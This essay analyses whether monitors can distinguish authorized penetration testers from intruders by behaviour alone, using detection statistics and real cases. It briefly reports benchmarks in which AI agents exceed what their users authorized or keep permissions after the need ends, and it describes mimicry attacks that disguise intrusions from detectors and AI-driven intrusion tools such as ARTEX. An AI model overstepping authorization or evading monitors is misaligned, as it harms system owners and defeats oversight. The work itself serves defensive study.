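# Telling an authorized penetration tester from an attacker by behavior alone

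## Penetration tests, authorization and the traces that monitors read

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Companies and governments buy these tests from specialist firms or run them with their own staff, and the testers use much the same methods as criminals and spies. An analyst who sees somebody collecting passwords on a file server has to decide whether to cut the connection without knowing whether that person is a thief, a contractor with a signed authorization letter, or a colleague repairing a backup. The question is how far a record of the person's actions can show which it is.

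Penetration tests resemble attacks by design. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes penetration testing as work in which assessors imitate real attacks, often by launching real attacks on live systems and data with the tools that attackers commonly use. The US government's catalogue of security controls, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8 Mappings*, describes penetration testing similarly and adds that testers work within limits of time, resources and skill.

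### Kinds of test

For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve professional testers, mostly in Central Europe, about the jobs they take on. A penetration test in the narrow sense examines a single target in depth and takes one or two people five to ten days. An internal network test takes slightly longer. It assumes that an intruder has already got in ("assumed breach"), so the testers start inside the network and try to reach sensitive data or gain higher privileges. Red-teaming is the largest job and is always covert, with three or four people working for thirty days or more.

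NIST's glossary defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" to improve the organization's defenses. Without the word "authorized" and the stated aim, the definition would fit a group of criminals.

Authorized testers sometimes hide their activity, so hiding alone does not identify an attacker. In an overt test the organization's IT staff know about the work and consent to it, while in a covert test only upper management knows. Scarfone and colleagues note that covert testers have to slow their scans and other actions to escape the notice of the security staff. Some organizations therefore appoint a trusted third party, who checks whether an attack is under way before the defenders respond. Security staff call this kind of check deconfliction, which means asking the people who run a test whether an observed action is part of it.

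In a bug bounty, by contrast, the owner of a system publishes a standing invitation to outside researchers to look for flaws, and usually pays for valid reports. According to NHIMG, an industry group concerned with machine accounts, the published rules list the systems, methods and reporting channels the owner allows. The owner may consent to the activity without knowing in advance who will take part.

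### Who can authorize a test, and how much

Authorization is consent to an action on a system, given by someone entitled to give it. Its scope is the set of systems, methods and dates that the consent covers. A test's rules of engagement are its written terms, including its scope, limits and contacts. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* uses "scope" more narrowly, for what the testers examine, and leaves how they test to the rules of engagement. The wider sense suits monitoring better, since a forbidden method used on a permitted system is still outside the consent.

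An organization's own policies usually prohibit attacks on its systems, and the rules of engagement lift that prohibition for named people. NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* describes the document as giving the test team authority to carry out defined activities without asking for further permission. Scarfone and colleagues advise that at least the leader of the test team and the organization's senior management sign it.

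Management can consent only for what the organization controls. If some of its systems sit on another company's network, the owner of that network must usually agree in writing too, and a similar problem arises with machines that several organizations share. Mistakes about who can consent can lead to arrest. In Iowa, sheriff's deputies arrested two testers inside a county courthouse that the state's court administration had hired them to break into.

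Consent can also be very specific. The plan for a test should list the addresses the testers may attack, the addresses they must leave alone, their working hours and the techniques they may use. The NIST guide's example of an exclusion is a payroll database that the organization considers too important to risk. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, a working document from a testing firm, allows password spraying (trying a few likely passwords against many accounts) at no more than one attempt per account per hour. A second attempt on the same account within the hour would be unauthorized, even though the tester, the system and the kind of action would be the same.

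### What a monitor can see

A trace is the time-ordered record of actions that a monitor can see. A monitor is any person, program or AI model that reads traces and decides whether to allow, flag or block the actions. On a company network, a trace typically combines several kinds of log. Logon records list the account, the machine, the time and whether the attempt succeeded. Process records show which program started, under which account, and often which program launched it. Command-line records contain the text of each command. Network records list the two addresses of a connection, its timing, the amount of data transferred and sometimes the content. Many systems also log which files an account opened or changed.

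None of these fields records a contract or a motive. A logon record identifies an account, not the person using it, because anyone with the password can log on. Traces are also incomplete. Some machines keep no useful logs, encryption hides the content of many connections, and monitors can't see what attackers do on their own computers.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured one such gap at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They compared the center's network alerts from 2018 to 2022 with its forensic reports on eleven successful attacks from the same period. The alerts could not reveal four of the attacks. They found that network monitoring was poor at catching the first compromise of a machine and the quiet activity that followed.

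A security operations center, or SOC, reads these traces. Its software gathers logs into one place and applies rules to them, and a match produces an alert. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a university SOC where researchers spent about fourteen months. Most of the analysts there were students doing first-tier work. They reviewed each alert, gathered evidence from logs and security tools, decided whether the activity was benign or needed escalation, and wrote up the result in a ticket. The written procedures were not enough for this work, and analysts also needed local knowledge of the university's systems, its users and the alerts that kept coming back.

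They need it because most alerts have nothing to do with a successful attack. The nine-member SOC that Yang and colleagues studied received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, and only about 0.01% were connected with a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attempts. The largest group, 49%, were benign triggers, meaning the detector correctly identified a behavior that had a legitimate explanation. The center runs an unusually open research network, used by researchers all over the world, so the proportions at a bank, for example, could be quite different.

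Most analysts and researchers take their names for the actions in a trace from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of adversary tactics and techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE and based on real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). A tactic is an intruder's immediate aim, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, such as guessing passwords, and a sub-technique is a more specific variety. The October version for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, along with 106 "data components", the kinds of record where the actions may appear (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) notes that testers also widely use the catalogue as a foundation for red-teaming. An ATT&CK label therefore means that intruders are known to take that kind of action, but does not show whether an intruder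 took it in a given case.

### One trace, told three times

Suppose the monitor at a manufacturing company has the following trace. The third column gives the ATT&CK tactic an analyst might assign to each step if an intruder had taken it.

| Step | What the trace records | Possible ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A staff account logs on | Initial access |
| 2 | The account queries the company directory for users and groups | Discovery |
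| 3 | The same machine scans the file servers | Discovery |
| 4 | It runs a command remotely on one of them | Lateral movement |
| 5 | A process on that server reads stored credentials | Credential access |
| 6 | An administrator account logs on | Privilege escalation |
| 7 | That account packs the finance folder into an archive | Collection |
| 8 | The archive goes to an address outside the company | Exfiltration |

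In the first version, the company has hired a firm to test its internal network. The tester logs on with an ordinary staff account that the company gave her. She queries the directory for user accounts and their groups, then scans the file servers listed in her rules of engagement. She runs a remote command on one of them and finds credentials there, left by an old backup job, that open an administrator account. Management wants to know whether an intruder could steal the financial records and has agreed to let her try. She archives the finance folder, sends it to a server her firm rented for the test, and writes her report.

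Now suppose there is no test, and the company is moving its finance records to an outside hosting provider. An administrator logs on with his everyday staff account. He queries the directory to see who will need access after the move, and scans the file servers because the inventory is out of date. He runs a remote command on the old finance server to check its disk. The backup job there uses an administrator account whose password nobody wrote down, so he retrieves it from the server, logs on with it, archives the finance folder and sends it to the provider. A careful security manager would disapprove, but the company has told him to do this work.

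In the third version, an extortionist has bought a stolen password from someone who runs fake logon pages. He logs in as a member of staff and uses the directory to learn whose accounts are worth taking over. The scan shows him where the files are. He uses a remote command to get onto a server, finds the backup job's credentials, becomes an administrator, and copies the finance folder to a machine he controls. On Monday he will threaten to publish it.

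Each of the eight steps is a dual-use action, one that serves both legitimate work and attack. The directory query is a well-documented case. Microsoft, whose Defender for Identity product raises alerts about such queries, observes that intruders often gather information with tools that come with the operating system, so even the program's name may not help. Legitimate software sets off the same kind of alert. Liongard, which sells IT inventory software, warns customers that its product's broad directory query can appear in Microsoft's Sentinel monitoring system as account discovery, with the ATT&CK label attached, because Sentinel cannot tell authorized management tools from malicious reconnaissance. Liongard, which has an interest in clearing its own product, calls the result a false positive, but "benign trigger" is more accurate because the query did take place.

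Three real traces would seldom match this closely. The three people might differ in pace, tools or mistakes, and those differences could be useful evidence. But where people with and without permission can produce the same records, nobody can tell them apart from the records alone.

### Three questions that run together

"Is this an attack?" can mean at least three things: whether the behavior resembles an attack, whether someone entitled to authorize it did so, and whether its purpose is harmful. Authorization and good purpose are different, but they are easy to confuse because they occur together in the stories above. The tester and the administrator have permission and mean well, while the extortionist has no permission and means harm.

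Authorization and intent don't always match. A tester who goes into a payroll database excluded from the test, hoping to give the client a fuller report, acts without authorization but means no harm. So does a stranger who breaks into a company uninvited and then reports the flaw. An accountant may have every right to open the finance folder but do so to sell the contents to a competitor. This last case is an insider threat, meaning harm done by someone with valid access, and it may not resemble an attack because the accountant is opening files she reads every week.

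The categories in daily use blur these distinctions. Under Microsoft's *View and Manage security alerts*, analysts sort each alert into one of three classes. A true positive is a malicious action, a false positive is a report of something that did not happen, and a "benign true positive" is a real action that was not malicious, with a penetration test as the first example. The scheme rightly separates resemblance from malice, but it has no class for authorization, so the tester in the payroll database could be labeled benign along with the tester who kept to the rules. Yang and colleagues instead separate attacks that succeeded from attacks that failed. A detector trained on either set of labels would learn something about attacks but might learn very little about whether an action was authorized.

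The main question is whether a monitor can distinguish the authorized tester from the intruder, and either of them from the administrator. In the strict form of the question, the monitor has only the trace of their actions. In the looser form, it also has some outside context, such as the rules of engagement, a work order for the server move, or the telephone number of the person running the test.

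Scarfone and colleagues' advice to defenders belongs to the looser form. They recommend that the test plan list the addresses the testers will work from, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack, and that the testers log every action with its time, tool, command and source address. In a covert test, the source address may not identify the testers, because they can work from an independent network that makes their activity harder for security staff to trace to them. If a real intrusion happens during a test, the guide recommends that the testers stop work on the affected systems while the organization responds. Clearing the remote command in step 4 therefore requires someone to establish that this particular command was part of the test, not just that a test was scheduled that week.

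## Whether authorization can be read from actions alone

One trace fitted the tester, the administrator and the extortionist. A short argument suggests that cases like this will always be possible:

Premise 1: Authorization is a relation between an actor, an owner and a system.

Premise 2: The same actions can occur with authorization or without it.

Premise 3: A monitor that sees only the actions responds in the same way whenever the actions are the same.

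A monitor that uses only actions as evidence must treat an authorized penetration tester and an attacker alike when their actions match, so it gets one of them wrong.

The relation in premise 1 arguably has more than three terms. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a way to monitor AI agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions with software tools. The method checks each interaction against a relation that covers who acts, on whose behalf, with which tool, on what data, at what time and, where relevant, for what purpose. Brömme writes that technical success does not prove that an action was authorized.

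One example is enough to support Premise 2, and *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test for AI agents that do office work, deliberately includes many. It uses pairs of simulated workplaces in which the same request is authorized in one and prohibited in the other. The two workplaces look identical to the agent until it checks the record that determines whether the request is authorized.

Premise 3 is close to a definition, since a monitor is a rule that takes a trace and returns a decision. Having the monitor flip a coin would not help, because the coin would favor neither case. The argument works only if "the actions" means what the suspected person does on the monitored systems. Consent is also an action, since somebody signs the rules of engagement and emails them to the testers. A monitor that recorded everything everybody did would therefore record the authorization. On the narrower reading, *Faramesh*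 (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, takes the same position: "Authorization correctness cannot be inferred from observability alone."

Some violations do not show up in the record of any single run. Suppose an AI agent is allowed to email price offers to suppliers and, for a different job, to read a confidential file. If the file's contents influence an offer, the agent has misused the file, but the email looks ordinary. Detecting the misuse would require comparing two runs that differ only in the file's contents. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) surveys monitors for AI agents and finds none that makes this comparison. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes a proof by Pandey and colleagues that certain violations of this sort cannot be detected by any monitor that judges actions locally and never raises a false alarm.

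### Five hard cases

A tester's contract ends at midnight, but her scan runs until 00:20. The trace has the exact time of every connection, but not the contract's end date. If the client had extended the contract by a day, the same twenty minutes of scanning would have been authorized. Her behavior does not change at midnight, so a detector that uses behavior alone cannot detect that her authorization has ended.

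Access often continues after permission ends. *CreepScope* (2026) measures whether an AI agent can still use a permission after the legitimate need for it has ended. It notes that every call in a trace can be permitted while an exploitable permission stays open for several more steps. Something similar can happen when people lose their jobs. The Justice Department charged two federal contractors, the brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, with accessing computers without authorization after their employment ended. According to Gadget Review's *Former Federal Contractor Wiped 96 Government Databases in Revenge Attack*, Muneeb still had working access after he was fired. Logon records from before and just after the firing could have looked much the same.

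Suppose the rules of engagement cover 31 consecutive addresses and the tester scans 32. The monitor records the scan of the extra address, but without the list of authorized addresses it can't determine that the scan is forbidden. It might infer that the tester went one address too far by mistake, but the client could just as easily have listed all 32. With the list, a very simple program could check whether each scanned address was in scope.

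Suppose a thief opens a tester's laptop while it is still connected to the client's network. This case is harder for the argument that actions alone can't show authorization, because the thief's habits may differ from the tester's. The account, machine and source address all match the test plan, so checking them would not expose the thief. The behavior might, if the thief searches for things the tester already knew. Actions can therefore be better evidence than documents. But they would show only that someone else was probably at the keyboard, which would also be true if a colleague from the testing firm had taken over for the night. Brömme's scheme allows a third answer, "unknown", when the monitor cannot establish an identity. That seems the right answer here until someone calls the testing firm.

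**Consent from a manager who had no right to give it.** A manager signs a letter authorizing a test of servers that belong to another company, and the tester believes the letter is valid. She works exactly as she would if it were valid, because her behavior depends on whether she believes she is authorized. Of the five cases, this is probably the clearest support for premise 2.

Documents can also leave the question of authorization open. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, the two testers arrested at a county courthouse in Iowa in September 2019, had written authorization from the state's judicial branch. They would have done the same things that night whether or not the branch had the right to consent. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reported that they faced burglary charges and bail of $100,000, and that prosecutors dropped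 the charges the following January. The county later agreed to pay $600,000 to settle their lawsuit for wrongful arrest and defamation, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*.

Suppose a stranger breaks into a company's server, takes nothing, and writes to the security team the next morning to explain how. Even if the company is grateful, the break-in was unauthorized because the company had not consented beforehand. The same break-in and message would have been authorized if the company had published a bug bounty that covered the server and the method. A monitor that treated a helpful report as a sign of authorization would therefore misjudge the stranger, and it couldn't judge anyone until their work was over.

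People who know all the facts can still disagree about where an authorization ends. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether AI agents exceed what their users have allowed. Its automated judges, which read the full record of each task, always agreed with human reviewers on whether the agent had finished the task, and agreed 97% of the time on whether it had overstepped. In the remaining cases, a judge could read some context as permission where a human read it more narrowly.

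### How much a trace should change the odds

The argument shows that identical traces are possible, but not how common they are. It also doesn't show what an analyst should conclude from traces that are merely similar, which depends on probabilities.

Suppose that four out of five cases on her desk are authorized tests and one is an intrusion. Before she opens the next trace, the odds of an intrusion are 1 to 4. These are the prior odds. Bayes' rule gives the odds after she has read it:

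posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this trace in an intrusion divided by the probability of seeing it in an authorized test. If the odds of an intrusion start at 1 to 4 and the trace is six times as likely in an intrusion as in a test, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. If intruders and testers produce the trace equally often, the ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1 to 4, and reading the log gives the analyst no reason to change her estimate.

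A trace can look alarming and still be as likely to occur in an authorized test as in an intrusion. Suppose that out of every 100 cases, 90 are administration, 8 are authorized tests and 2 are intrusions. Suppose also that a trace shows someone collecting passwords, which is 50 times as likely to occur in a test or an intrusion as in administration. Multiplying each group's number of cases by its relative likelihood gives weights of 90, 400 and 100. The probability of an intrusion has risen from 2% to about 17%, so the analyst is right to pay attention, but a test is still four times as likely as an intrusion. A detector can therefore be very good at finding attack-like behavior without helping to distinguish testers from intruders.

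### The largest gap a detector can achieve

The likelihood ratio applies to one trace, but judging a detector requires considering all the traces that attackers and authorized testers produce. The detection rate is the share of intrusions that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of authorized tests that it flags. A useful detector has a large gap between the two.

The largest possible gap has a name, the total variation distance. Imagine every rule of the form "flag these traces and ignore the rest". For each rule, work out what share of intrusions it flags and what share of authorized tests, and subtract. The total variation distance is the biggest difference that any rule achieves. It is 0 if the two groups produce the same traces equally often, and 1 if no trace from one group ever occurs in the other. The limit on detectors follows at once:

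detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

This is a standard result in statistics, and *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) applies it to software that monitors itself for failures. The result holds equally for a person with a checklist and an AI model if they see only the traces.

If the distance between tests and intrusions is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of intrusions must also flag at least 60% of authorized tests, because 0.9 minus 0.3 is 0.6. The invented figures below show how a distance of 0.3 might arise.

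| What the trace shows | Share of authorized tests | Share of intrusions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime work on a few machines | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Daytime work on many machines | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Night work on a few machines | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Night work on many machines | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. The differences sum to 60 points, so the distance is 30 points, or 0.3. Flagging all night work achieves this distance, because it catches 60% of intrusions and flags 30% of tests. To catch 90% of intrusions, a company must also flag some daytime work. With these figures, it must then flag at least 80% of its authorized tests, compared with 60% in the general limit. That limit is the lowest false-alarm rate possible at that distance, and it may not be achievable for real groups.

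*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) discusses how to find the true distance in the case of software that tries to tell students' essays from AI-written text. If a program sorts equal numbers of the two kinds with accuracy *a*, the distance between them is at least 2*a* − 1, so a program that is right 65% of the time shows that the distance is at least 0.3. Failure is much less informative, because a program that does no better than chance may be a bad program. Even many failed detectors would not prove that testers and intruders are inseparable.

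### Testers are not all alike

Authorized testers differ from each other, so treating them as one group hides how often a detector would wrongly flag those who behave most like attackers. Garland makes a similar point about students and AI-writing detectors. Suppose 10% of students write in a way that is only 0.05 away from AI output. A detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays must also wrongly flag at least 75% of those students, which is 7.5% of all students, or about 750 at a university with 10,000. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning does not depend on how the detector works.

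Some penetration testing firms run noisy scans during office hours, and a detector might learn to recognize them. But a good red team deliberately behaves like real intruders. If the total variation distance between the red team's traces and the intruders' is 0.05, a detector that catches 80% of the intrusions must also flag at least 75% of the red team's work. The average false alarm rate over all tests could look acceptable even if nearly all the false alarms fell on the most skilled testers.

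A company might instead insist that no testing firm have more than 1% of its tests flagged. Garland's second result implies that the detector can then catch at most 6% of intrusions if the firm closest to the intruders is 0.05 away from them. The company could avoid this limit by finding out which firm it is dealing with, but then it would be using more than the trace.

### Why context can help and cannot hurt

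Additional context, such as a calendar of booked tests, can raise the total variation distance but never lower it. The monitor can still use every rule it had before by ignoring the calendar, and it can also use new rules that consult the calendar. The total variation distance is the largest gap over all available rules, so adding rules cannot reduce it.

The distance can rise a lot. Suppose every authorized test falls on a day booked in the calendar, and one intrusion in ten also does. The rule "flag attack-like behavior when no test is booked" then catches 90% of intrusions and flags no authorized tests, so the distance is at least 0.9. The calendar doesn't help detect an intruder who arrives during a test. For that, the monitor needs more detailed information, such as the testers' own log of their commands.

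If a company keeps only the label "credential access" and discards the full command, an analyst who sees the label can't tell testers from attackers any better than an ideal analyst who sees both, and may do worse.

Cao and colleagues ran an experiment on this kind of information, though they studied program failure rather than authorization. They had AI agents write programs to play the arcade game Seaquest, along with checks meant to raise an alarm if the programs stopped working. When they changed the rules of the game, the checks missed 52% of the resulting failures. Letting the checks also examine relevant relationships already in the game's records cut the miss rate to under 4%, while adding irrelevant relationships left it at 50%.

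The guarantee applies only to the best possible rule, so a particular detector may still get worse with more input if its designers train it badly or if it gives weight to irrelevant details. The guarantee also assumes that the two groups keep behaving as before. Once intruders know that analysts trust the test calendar, some will try to find out what is in it. Context can also be wrong, as with the manager who authorized testing on someone else's servers.

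Authorization also has to be checked before acting. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, some records are off limits unless a certain condition holds. An agent that opens such a record before checking the condition will also open it in the workplace where that is prohibited, so it must check first to finish the authorized task without risking a violation. A company takes much the same risk when it lets an unexplained remote command run and looks up the authorization later.

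### The objection that real testers and intruders differ

Real traces from testers and intruders are seldom identical, so there is rarely a need to separate identical ones. Testers work to a contract and write reports, while intruders want money or secrets, and some of this will show in how they work. This is compatible with Premise 2, which is only that the same actions *can* occur with and without permission. The premise would hold even if the total variation distance between the two groups' traces were 0.8. How much their habits differ has to be measured.

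But a difference in habits is only evidence of which group a person probably belongs to, not of whether anyone consented. If testers usually run noisy scans, a noisy intruder is more likely to be mistaken for a tester, and a quiet tester for an intruder. Habits can also change. If a company's analysts ignore whatever looks like a penetration test, intruders have a reason to imitate one.

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) introduced the term "mimicry attack" for a related form of imitation, in which an intrusion is disguised as behavior that a detector accepts as normal. Wagner and Soto studied a detector that learned the usual sequences of requests a program makes to its operating system. They found a version of a known attack that matched those sequences and had much the same harmful effect. They examined only one attack on one program under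 one detector, and they did not run the modified attack on a protected machine. They concluded that it was "not clear how serious a threat mimicry attacks will be in practice".

Later results on imitation are mixed. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual machines, cites a study in which imitation defeated every detector tested without weakening the attacks. Those detectors build a graph of which programs, files and connections affected one another. Designers of newer detectors have tested their own systems against the same kind of imitation. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), it modestly lowered the detector's overall score but did not conceal the malicious behavior. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable detection with a method that learns what is normal for each identity on the system, so activity that is harmless from one identity can look suspicious from another.

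These replies are good evidence that imitation doesn't always work. They are weaker evidence that it will keep failing, because both used an existing imitation technique, and an attacker who studied the new detectors might find a better one. *ProvAgent* also fits the point about context, since its method relies on tying behavior to identity.

If an intruder reproduces authorized behavior in every respect that the monitor can see, the distance between the two is 0 and no detector can tell them apart, even in principle. Few intruders could do this, because they want something from the system and have to take the steps that get it. In a penetration test, however, the red team does much of the imitating, because the client pays it to behave like an intruder. The better the team does its job, the smaller the distance becomes.

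### The objection from long sequences

A single directory query reveals very little, but a monitor may see thousands of actions over several weeks, and small differences add up. Suppose each action is either fast or slow, and intruders act fast 55% of the time and testers 45%. The distance between the two groups for one action is only 0.1. After 100 independent actions, flagging anyone who was fast more than half the time catches about 82% of intruders and flags about 13% of testers. After 400 actions, the figures are over 97% and about 2%. Garland cites a general result by Chakraborty and colleagues that when the distance for one sample is *d*, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/*d*² independent samples.

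This objection is the most damaging to a strong version of the argument. If testers and intruders behave differently at all, longer observation may reveal the difference, and an analyst who has watched an account for a month should usually trust her judgment more than one who has seen a single alert.

The calculation assumes that actions are independent, but actions in a real trace depend heavily on each other. In the eight-step example, anyone who has retrieved the backup job's credentials is likely to log on as an administrator next, whatever their purpose, so the logon adds little evidence of whether they are authorized. If a tester and an intruder work through the same checklist, 400 steps may carry hardly more information than the choice of checklist. If testers and intruders produce whole sequences with the same probabilities, the distance stays at 0 however long the monitor watches.

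Long observation also can't settle whether the tester whose contract expired at midnight is still authorized. A month of records would show with great confidence only that she is the same professional tester as before. If a monitor needs 400 actions to reach a decision, it has to allow the first 399.

### Acts that give the intruder away

Authorized testers very rarely demand a ransom or destroy their client's records. If a trace ends with either, the likelihood ratio in favor of an attack can be large enough to outweigh any reasonable prior odds. Destruction does not strictly prove a lack of consent, because a company could agree to a destructive exercise on a copy of its data, and administrators routinely delete old databases. But an analyst who sees live databases being deleted should not spend long on the possibility that the owner consented.

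This evidence can arrive too late to prevent the harm. The extortionist's trace matches the tester's through all eight steps and differs only when he makes his threat on Monday. By then he has the finance records, and cutting off his access will not get them back. For prevention, the relevant measure is therefore the total variation distance just before the harm, which may be far smaller than the distance over the complete trace.

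The Akhter case shows how short the interval can be. The indictment alleges that Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases of US government information on or about the day he was fired. CyberScoop's *Twins with hacking history charged in insider data breach* reports that he and his twin brother, Sohaib, allegedly began stealing and destroying data minutes after they lost their jobs. Mass deletion could appear in the records only once databases were already being deleted. A jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026, according to Gadget Review.

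Late evidence can still be useful. The Justice Department alleges that, before deleting the databases, the brothers issued commands to stop other people from changing them. A monitor that recognized this preparation might have had a brief chance to intervene. Stopping the deletions after the third database would still save the other 93, and good backups can make some destruction reversible. Theft is harder to undo, because the owner cannot recall a copy. A spy who takes the finance folder and never contacts the company may not commit any of these revealing acts.

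## How testers, administrators, automation and intruders differ in practice

The habits of testers and intruders are hard to compare because the evidence comes from different sources. Testers give interviews and write about their work, but intruders mostly don't, so evidence about intruders comes largely from security firms that investigate break-ins. That evidence leaves out intruders who were never detected.

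Happe and Cito give a detailed account of the testers' side, based on interviews with twelve people who had an average of nine years' experience. The interviews typically lasted 55 minutes. They recruited interviewees through security firms, conferences, competitions and personal recommendations, so well-connected specialists are probably overrepresented. They interviewed nobody who breaks in illegally. They defend this partly by citing earlier analyses, including one of a ransomware gang's manuals, which found that such gangs' activities are a subset of what red teams do. If so, any differences between testers and intruders must lie mainly in how often, how fast and in what order they take the steps.

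The interviewees said a typical internal test starts quietly and gets louder. Testers first listen on the network for passwords and look through shared folders that anyone can open, avoiding the noisiest automated attacks at this stage. With an ordinary user's account, they search more folders and take over more accounts. Once they have administrator rights on one machine, they move from machine to machine until they control a domain administrator account, which governs the whole network. An intruder has good reason to follow the same order, since being caught early is the most damaging.

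Two interviewees said that testers often get the domain administrator's credentials in the first phase, note them, and keep trying other attacks until the agreed time runs out. The client is paying for a list of weaknesses, so a second way in is worth reporting too. An intruder who already has those credentials gains little from trying other attacks, and each attempt risks discovery. An analyst who sees someone do this could reasonably raise her estimate that it is a test. But the evidence is limited, and an intruder might also collect spare accounts in case the first one stops working.

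### Noise and pace

Noisy activity is a less reliable sign of a tester than it once seemed. Lewis (2013), in *How To Spot a Penetration Tester in Your Network*, an article published by the security firm NCC Group, argued that testers are easy to detect because they have to find as many weaknesses as possible in a short time and, unlike malicious intruders, rarely try to evade detection. But he also thought that some successful hacking groups gave little thought to the trail they left. He had just been reading about one such group, APT1, whose tools resembled those of testers.

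Smith and Chris (2010), in *Why Black Hats Always Win*, had made a similar comparison. They wrote that testers run loud automated scans and often want the client to notice, because they are partly testing its response. Intruders often know in advance what is vulnerable and can skip the scan. Both pieces draw on professional experience and neither counts cases, and Smith and Chris thank the unknown intruders whose techniques and goals "we can only guess at".

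More recent figures suggest that many intruders are in a hurry. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyzes 661 cases that the security company's response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025, mostly at organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median time between the start of an attack and its detection was three days. Intruders made their first attempt on Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages a network's accounts, after a median of 3.4 hours. Sophos thinks the pressure to stay ahead of defenders may make intruders easier to notice than they intend. The testers in the interviews had seven to ten days for an internal test. These periods give little support to the idea that the tester is the one in a hurry, although they are not strictly comparable because the three days end when somebody notices the intruder.

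AI has weakened the old rule further. In the summer of 2026 a Chinese engineer released ARTEX, a free penetration-testing program that lets AI agents scan, break into and move through networks with little human direction. Criminals and state hackers soon began using it. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The program makes so many attempts that it will set off alarms, but it works too fast for defenders to keep up. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes this as trading stealth for speed. Stealth matters much less to an intruder who expects to have the data before anyone reacts.

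Nor does a quiet trace point to an intruder, since red teams hide too.

### Working hours

Sophos found that intruders deployed ransomware outside business hours, by the victim's local time, in 88.1% of cases. For data theft the share was 78.9%. If business hours are 8am to 6pm on weekdays, as Sophos defines them elsewhere in its analysis, they cover 50 of the week's 168 hours, so someone acting at random times would be outside them 70% of the time. The data theft figure is only slightly above that. The pattern is clearer in a separate set of 321 attacks, where 37.1% started between 11pm and 3am, more than twice the share that an even spread would give.

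How strongly a transfer's timing suggests an intrusion depends on when the testers work, which depends on the client. Rules of engagement often fix the hours. A client who wants somebody on hand if a server fails will choose the daytime, and one who is afraid of interrupting customers may choose the night. Suppose a testing firm does a fifth of its data transfers outside business hours. A transfer at night would then be about four times as likely in an intrusion as in a test, which would turn 1-to-4 odds of an intrusion into even odds. If the firm tested mainly at night, the same transfer would be almost no evidence of an intrusion.

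Timing is even less help with administrators, who install updates and restart servers at night because few people are at work then. Intruders prefer the night for the same reason, but they can also work in the daytime if they accept some extra risk that an employee will notice a strange window on the screen.

### Which systems, and whose

According to Smith and Chris, a typical tester mainly tries to break into as many machines as possible, because the number goes into the report. An intruder is more likely to want particular data and to choose machines that lead to it. On this account, break-ins across the whole network suggest a test, while a direct route to a target such as the payroll server suggests an intruder.

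But how many machines a tester covers depends on what the client has bought. In Happe and Cito's interviews, a vulnerability assessment, a quick search for known weaknesses, covered many machines in two to four days, while a penetration test had a single target. A red team had a mission, such as reaching a particular source code repository, and treated control of the network only as a step toward it, so its path would look like a thief's.

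Intruders also search more widely than they used to. Zorz reports an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, that skilled attackers were once scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left everybody else to automated scans. AI agents, he argues, are cheap enough to search an ordinary company's forgotten websites and old code. The FBI alert that Greig describes lists supplier portals, legacy services and employee applications among the neglected systems that ARTEX is good at finding. An exhaustive search is therefore weaker evidence of a tester following a checklist than it once was.

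Whether activity stays within the client's property is more informative than how many machines it reaches. A tester may not attack a supplier's server without the supplier's consent, even when it offers the easiest way in. Smith and Chris point out that nothing is off limits to an intruder, who may go through an internet provider, an employee's private email or a relative. If somebody uses a company's network to attack one of its suppliers, an authorized test becomes much less likely. Staying inside the network is only weak evidence of a test, because many intruders never leave it either and have no need to if the data they want is there.

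### Tools, settings and source addresses

A program's default settings can identify it. Nmap, a free program for mapping networks, sends a machine a short message called a ping to check whether it is switched on. Lewis shows that an ordinary ping carries some content while Nmap's default ping carries none, and gives a one-line rule for detecting empty pings. Testers often keep the defaults because changing them takes time and clients usually don't care. Seven of Happe and Cito's twelve interviewees mentioned Nmap, and eight mentioned Nessus, a commercial scanner that looks for known weaknesses.

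An intruder can use the same free tools. Sophos encountered Impacket, a free collection of programs for Windows networks that is also popular with testers, more often than any other attack tool. It made up 36% of the tools recorded, and its use had risen by 83% in a year. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product built for red teams and long popular with criminals, only just ranked in the top 35. A detector that treated Cobalt Strike as the sign of a serious intruder would have become less effective as its use declined.

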